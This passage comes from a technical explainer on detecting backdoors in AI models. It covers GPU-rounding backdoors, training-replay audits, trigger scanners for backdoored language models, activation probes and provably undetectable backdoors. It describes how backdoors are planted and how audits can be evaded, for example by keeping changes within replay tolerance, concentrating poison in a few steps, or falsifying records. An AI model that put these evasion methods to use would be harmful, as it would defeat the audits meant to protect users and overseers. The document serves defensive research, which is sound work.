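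Engineers could then run a standard memory test on the four GPUs. If all of them pass, and the errors return only when that tenant's program runs, an attack becomes more likely. Passing is weak evidence on its own, because some defective GPUs also pass offline tests. The GPU model matters too, because the published attacks work on GDDR6 cards and not on the HBM cards in most training clusters.

The comparison helps little when one company runs a single job on the whole cluster, because every error then occurs under the same tenant. An attacker who stays on one GPU would also leave an error pattern much like a bad chip's. Lin and colleagues suggest monitoring for sudden rises in corrected errors or row remapping, but they leave a detailed study to future work, so the method's recall and false-positive rate are unknown.

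### Different answers from healthy GPUs

Möller and colleagues built backdoors that depend on rounding differences between types of GPU, so they need no memory error while the model runs. Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, which makes their rounding differ slightly. In one calculation whose exact result is 1, an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. Such differences rarely change a model's answer, because the top category's score usually leads by much more.

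The attacker removes this lead for one chosen image by adjusting the weights until the top two categories are almost tied. Further small changes to the weights, or to their order, then make the two GPUs disagree. Suppose an H100 gives "stop sign" a score of 7.000001 and "speed limit" 7.000000. If an A100 gives "stop sign" the same score but "speed limit" 7.000002, it outputs "speed limit" instead. A company that tests the model on one type of GPU and deploys it on another could miss the error.

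The experiments covered three image models and five GPU configurations, with 100 randomly chosen images for each pair of configurations. With 32-bit weights, the average success rate for each GPU was 94% to 98% for a vision transformer and 100% for EfficientNetV2-S. It was also 100% for ResNet-18, except between a whole A100 and a partitioned one, which produced identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

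Making one GPU configuration disagree with all the others was harder, with success rates from 64% to 99%. The success rate fell as the attacker targeted more images, and the method became ineffective beyond four. An attack counted as successful if the GPUs gave different answers, so these rates don't show that an attacker can choose which wrong answer a GPU gives.

Möller and colleagues tested several defences:

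| Defence | Share of backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Adding noise to the input | Most with noise below roughly 0.01% of each value, and rapidly fewer above that |
| Changing the number of inputs processed together | Almost all to almost none, depending on the model and GPUs |
| Using lower precision for part of the calculation | 10–25% |
| One step of fine-tuning on clean data | 0–6% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | Less than 1% |

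They recommend fine-tuning, which moves the two categories out of their near-tie. They did not test language models.

Every GPU in this attack rounds as designed, so ECC has nothing to correct and the driver has no error to log. Repeating the calculation on the same type of GPU, with the same software and settings, would normally give the same answer. A bitwise comparison between different types would not help either, because their results also differ for clean models. Comparing final answers from different types could expose the backdoor, but only if the test includes the chosen image. A record of which GPU model and software version handled each request would at least let engineers reproduce a suspicious answer.

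## Detecting backdoors by replaying training and testing the model

Poisoned data and GPU-dependent weights may leave no trace in hardware records. An auditor who suspects a backdoor can instead check how the developer trained the model, or test the finished model. Checking the training requires the developer's cooperation, but many tests of the finished model require only its files.

### Recomputing selected training steps

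For a training audit, the developer records the data, code, random seeds and regular checkpoints. An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint. ByteDance uses similar replays to find defective GPUs, but an auditor also has to consider that the developer may have falsified the records.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this kind of check so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves, and the owner of a shared training job could check others' work. Repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the checker repeats only some steps, starting with those that changed the weights most.

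Ordinary training is not exactly repeatable, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the tolerance has to be larger than the normal differences between repeated runs of the same steps, but much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. A dishonest developer can exploit this tolerance by making many changes that each fall within it.

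*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two safeguards. The first derives the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes even one bit of one document, the order no longer matches, so it is very hard to invent a second dataset that appears to lead to the same weights.

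The second safeguard uses the model's memory of what it has just read:

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training document

Memorization is how much lower the model's loss is on a document than on unseen text. If the losses are 3.1 and 3.4, for example, memorization is 0.3. It typically peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the document, then declines. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. The test needs 1% of the data, and the new checks together use about 1.3% as much compute as training.

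Repeating the affected part of the training can reveal undeclared documents, which a memorization test can't do because the checker doesn't know what to test for. In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, it revealed a 5% addition of computer code to the data for one segment between checkpoints. But Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions that plant a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues planted one with 250 documents in their experiments.

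### Getting the same bits from different GPUs

With an exact comparison, the checker needs no tolerance, but honest replays then have to match in every bit. A "deterministic" setting usually ensures only that a GPU repeats its own results. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several reasons why another type of chip may still disagree:

- It may add numbers in a different order.
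- It may round at different points. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 is 0.01 if the chip rounds the product first, but 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end.
- It may replace extremely small numbers with zero.
- It may generate different random numbers from the same seed.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) calculated in higher precision than they needed and rounded the intermediate results, which removes most small differences between GPUs. A value close to a rounding boundary can still round up on one GPU and down on another, so the trainer also shares its rounding decisions with the checker. The method gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models with 23 million and 117 million weights.

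The company Gensyn went further with OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn's software fixes the order of additions and the rounding on all supported hardware, so an auditor can repeat any training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. But on the 48 H100s that trained the model, this software was about five times slower than optimized PyTorch, the standard training software.

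Checking the whole run would take one H100 about two and a half years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. The estimate assumes about 15 minutes per step, based on the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single server, and about 86,000 steps, based on the run's speed and duration.

Exact replay takes less computation if the checker has the same type of GPU and the same software. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every result matched exactly. For a 7-billion-weight model, deterministic calculation and record-keeping slowed training by 13% to 50%, depending on sequence length.

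### An undeclared change and a declared poison

Suppose a developer adds an undeclared poisoned document to one training step. One weight is 0.5000 before the step and 0.4981 after it. The checker repeats the step with the declared data and gets 0.4983. An exact comparison would detect the difference of 0.0002, but a comparison with a tolerance of 0.0005 would miss it. Replay would also reveal a direct edit to the weights between two steps.

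Now suppose the same document is in the declared data, perhaps because the developer doesn't know it is poisoned. The replay includes it and also gives 0.4981, so the run passes. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove biases in the declared data, and ReplayAudit explicitly excludes this kind of poisoning. The audit does confirm which documents an investigator would have to search, although finding 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens could be very difficult.

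Even an undeclared change goes unnoticed if the checker picks the wrong steps. The steps after the change start from the altered weights, and the developer may have calculated them correctly, so they pass. If *k* of *N* steps are altered and the checker picks *s* at random, the chance of including at least one altered step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a single altered step, this is simply *s*/*N*. With 10,000 steps and 100 checks, the chance is 1%:

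| Altered steps among 10,000 | Chance that 100 random checks include one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.6% |
| 250 | 92.1% |

Catching a single altered step with 95% probability would require 9,500 checks. An attacker therefore has a reason to put all the poison into a few steps, provided the backdoor would survive the rest of training.

A checker may do better by choosing steps that look unusual. ReplayAudit ranks steps by the change in loss and the size of the weight update, and makes most of its checks in the top 15%. Xia, Xu and Wang tested this on 200-step fine-tuning runs, altering five steps in each. When they quadrupled the learning rate, which makes updates larger, ReplayAudit needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of picking an altered step, compared with 74 for random selection. When they skipped updates instead, the ranking did worse than random selection in two of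 three runs.

This ranking was not tested on undeclared poison. One poisoned document in a batch of millions of tokens would probably change the loss and the update very little, so the ranking may not help. It also relies on figures that the developer reports and could falsify.

A defective GPU can cause a mismatch, so a mismatch does not prove tampering either. Repeating the step on several healthy GPUs would show that the record is wrong, but not whether tampering or a defective GPU caused the error.

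Two newer proposals need less recomputation. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combined quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour with occasional replays, and tested the method on language models with up to 2 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove, without revealing the model's weights, how it performs on texts the auditor chooses. The computation required doesn't depend on how long the training took, but the proof covers only the finished model. It would be unlikely to expose a backdoor unless one of the auditor's texts contained the trigger.

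### Searching for the trigger

An auditor without training records can search the finished model for a trigger, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. The auditor usually doesn't know the harmful response either, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in their work on the BAIT scanner.

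Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow the search. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples from their training and can be made to repeat them. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
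2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt is only weakly linked to the piece in the model's attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to different prompts nearly identical, or more than doubles the share of insecure code.

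The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 that repeat a fixed hateful sentence and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In the six backdoored models it missed, the trigger was missing from either the extracted strings or the ten best candidates.

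They also ran two competing methods on the models with a fixed response:

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact harmful response. BAIT's percentages don't match a whole number of models out of 6 or 12 (43% is three out of seven), so they may not be strictly comparable.

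All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, so the test was narrower than the number of models suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other types of backdoor.

A backdoor triggered by a topic is one difficult case, because it has no fixed string to recover and a search for recurring strings has little to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that reacts when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts sampled from it in a simpler version of the scanner's first step, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

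### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing a prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple probes reached an AUROC above 99% on experimental backdoored models, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that set off the harmful behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked even though their developers used only general pairs of contrasting examples, without the trigger.

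Such a probe still reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for certifying it beforehand, unless the test inputs happen to include the trigger. An attacker who knows the probe could also train the model to evade it.

A probe built around the expected behaviour can miss a backdoor that is easy to recognize once the trigger is known. Two studies examined similar backdoors, in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to another language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) compared prompts with and without known triggers in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and found internal features that separated the two groups almost perfectly. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) instead applied probes that recognize languages to Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a nine-token Latin trigger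 during pretraining. The probes still classified the model's activity as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though it was about to write French.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

If a trusted earlier version exists, an auditor can check whether an update changed the model in an unusual way. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, do this for image classifiers with a method called MIST:

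1. They split the trusted training data into halves, train a model on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Fifteen repetitions with different splits show how much a clean update normally changes a model.
2. They run clean test images through the old and new versions of the suspect model. For each category, they make a histogram of the activations in a late layer and measure how far it has shifted.
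3. They combine the shifts into one number, *D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*). Here *x* is the list of shifts, *μ* is their average in clean updates, and Σ describes how they normally vary together.
4. They flag the update if *D*² exceeds a limit that only one clean update in 1,000 should exceed.

With a single category, *D*² is the square of the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. If clean updates shift the histogram by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a shift of 0.18 is four standard deviations above the average. *D*² is then 16, above the limit of 10.8, so MIST raises an alarm.

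The tests covered eight attacks and four sets of images. MIST missed 23 of the 80 backdoored models that classify faces, but only 11 of the 240 that classify objects, house numbers or traffic signs. Its average accuracy was 95%, compared with 75% for FeatuRE, the best of three older methods that look for a trigger. The comparison favours MIST, because the older methods don't use a clean earlier version of the model.

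After one more clean update, MIST's accuracy fell to 89%, mainly because of false alarms. Judging by the published accuracies, it flagged about 6 of 40 clean models, or 15%, far more than the intended 0.1%. Pasini and colleagues recommend remeasuring normal changes when new clean data becomes available. As with Michscan's power recordings, a backdoor already in the reference version would count as normal.

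### False alarms and unfamiliar backdoors

Most published tests include too few clean models to establish a low false-positive rate. *EntropyScan* (2026) has one of the larger sets, with 96 backdoored and 96 clean models that process both images and text. It looks for unusual patterns in how the model distributes its attention over an image. The last column gives the highest false-positive rate consistent with each test, at 95% confidence:

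| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | False-positive rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed response | 88% | 0 of 13 | 25% |
| MIST, after one update | 89% | 0 of 40 | 9% |
| EntropyScan | 97% | 0 of 96 | 4% |

These limits matter because backdoored models are presumably rare outside laboratories. In one test set described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), about half of the models were backdoored. If one in 1,000 models in a public collection had a backdoor, even a 1% false-positive rate would make most alarms false, as with defective GPUs.

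*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner's first test, on three backdoored and five clean language models. The scanner rated clean models "suspicious" because rare and special tokens can behave differently from ordinary text even without a backdoor.

Recall can also fall sharply when the attack changes. FeatuRE found all ten traffic-sign models whose trigger was a faint wave pattern, but none of the ten object classifiers with the same kind of trigger. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that ODSCAN, a detector for models that locate objects in pictures, was 50% accurate on backdoors that affect the whole scene, which is no better than guessing. The study's own detector was about 96% accurate on the same kind of attack.

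Older detection methods can also fail on a new type of model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers language models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best defence adapted from other types of model detected 54.8% of cases on average, while a method designed for these models detected 99.3%. In both studies, the same researchers reported the older method's failure and developed the better one, which other teams have yet to test against new attacks.

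### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, in two situations, better scanners can't detect every backdoor if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

In the first, the tester can only give the model inputs and observe the answers. The attacker builds a check for a digital signature into the model and keeps the secret signing key. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which makes it give the answer the attacker wants. A tester without the key can't produce such an input, so ordinary queries don't reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures in a reasonable amount of time. Someone who could inspect the model's internals might notice the check.

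In the second situation, the tester can inspect everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The attacker trains on clean data with the normal algorithm but secretly replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. The proofs cover particular simple networks and rest on one of two assumptions, depending on the network:

- **Continuous learning with errors:** No efficient method can distinguish random points from points with a hidden periodic pattern in one secret direction.
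- **Sparse principal component analysis:** No efficient method can detect slightly greater variation in a secret direction that involves only a few of the many coordinates.

Cryptographers consider these problems hard, but nobody has proved it. Unlike the result by Pichler and colleagues, which holds even for a detector with unlimited computing power, this one means that no practical detector could find the backdoor, though one with unlimited time could.

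The proofs don't show that ordinary poisoned data creates an undetectable backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner found many backdoors created with such data. The second proof also doesn't apply to today's large language models, which are far more complex than the networks it covers.

A training audit could block the second attack, which no test of the finished model can detect. The attacker has to choose the random numbers, but Choi and colleagues derive them from a hash of the dataset with a public formula, so a checker could recompute them and see whether the developer used different ones. This would not work if the training records were missing, but it may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it first. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a form of adversarial training that deliberately disturbs a model's activations made backdoor removal more effective in the tested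 models, without knowledge of the trigger.
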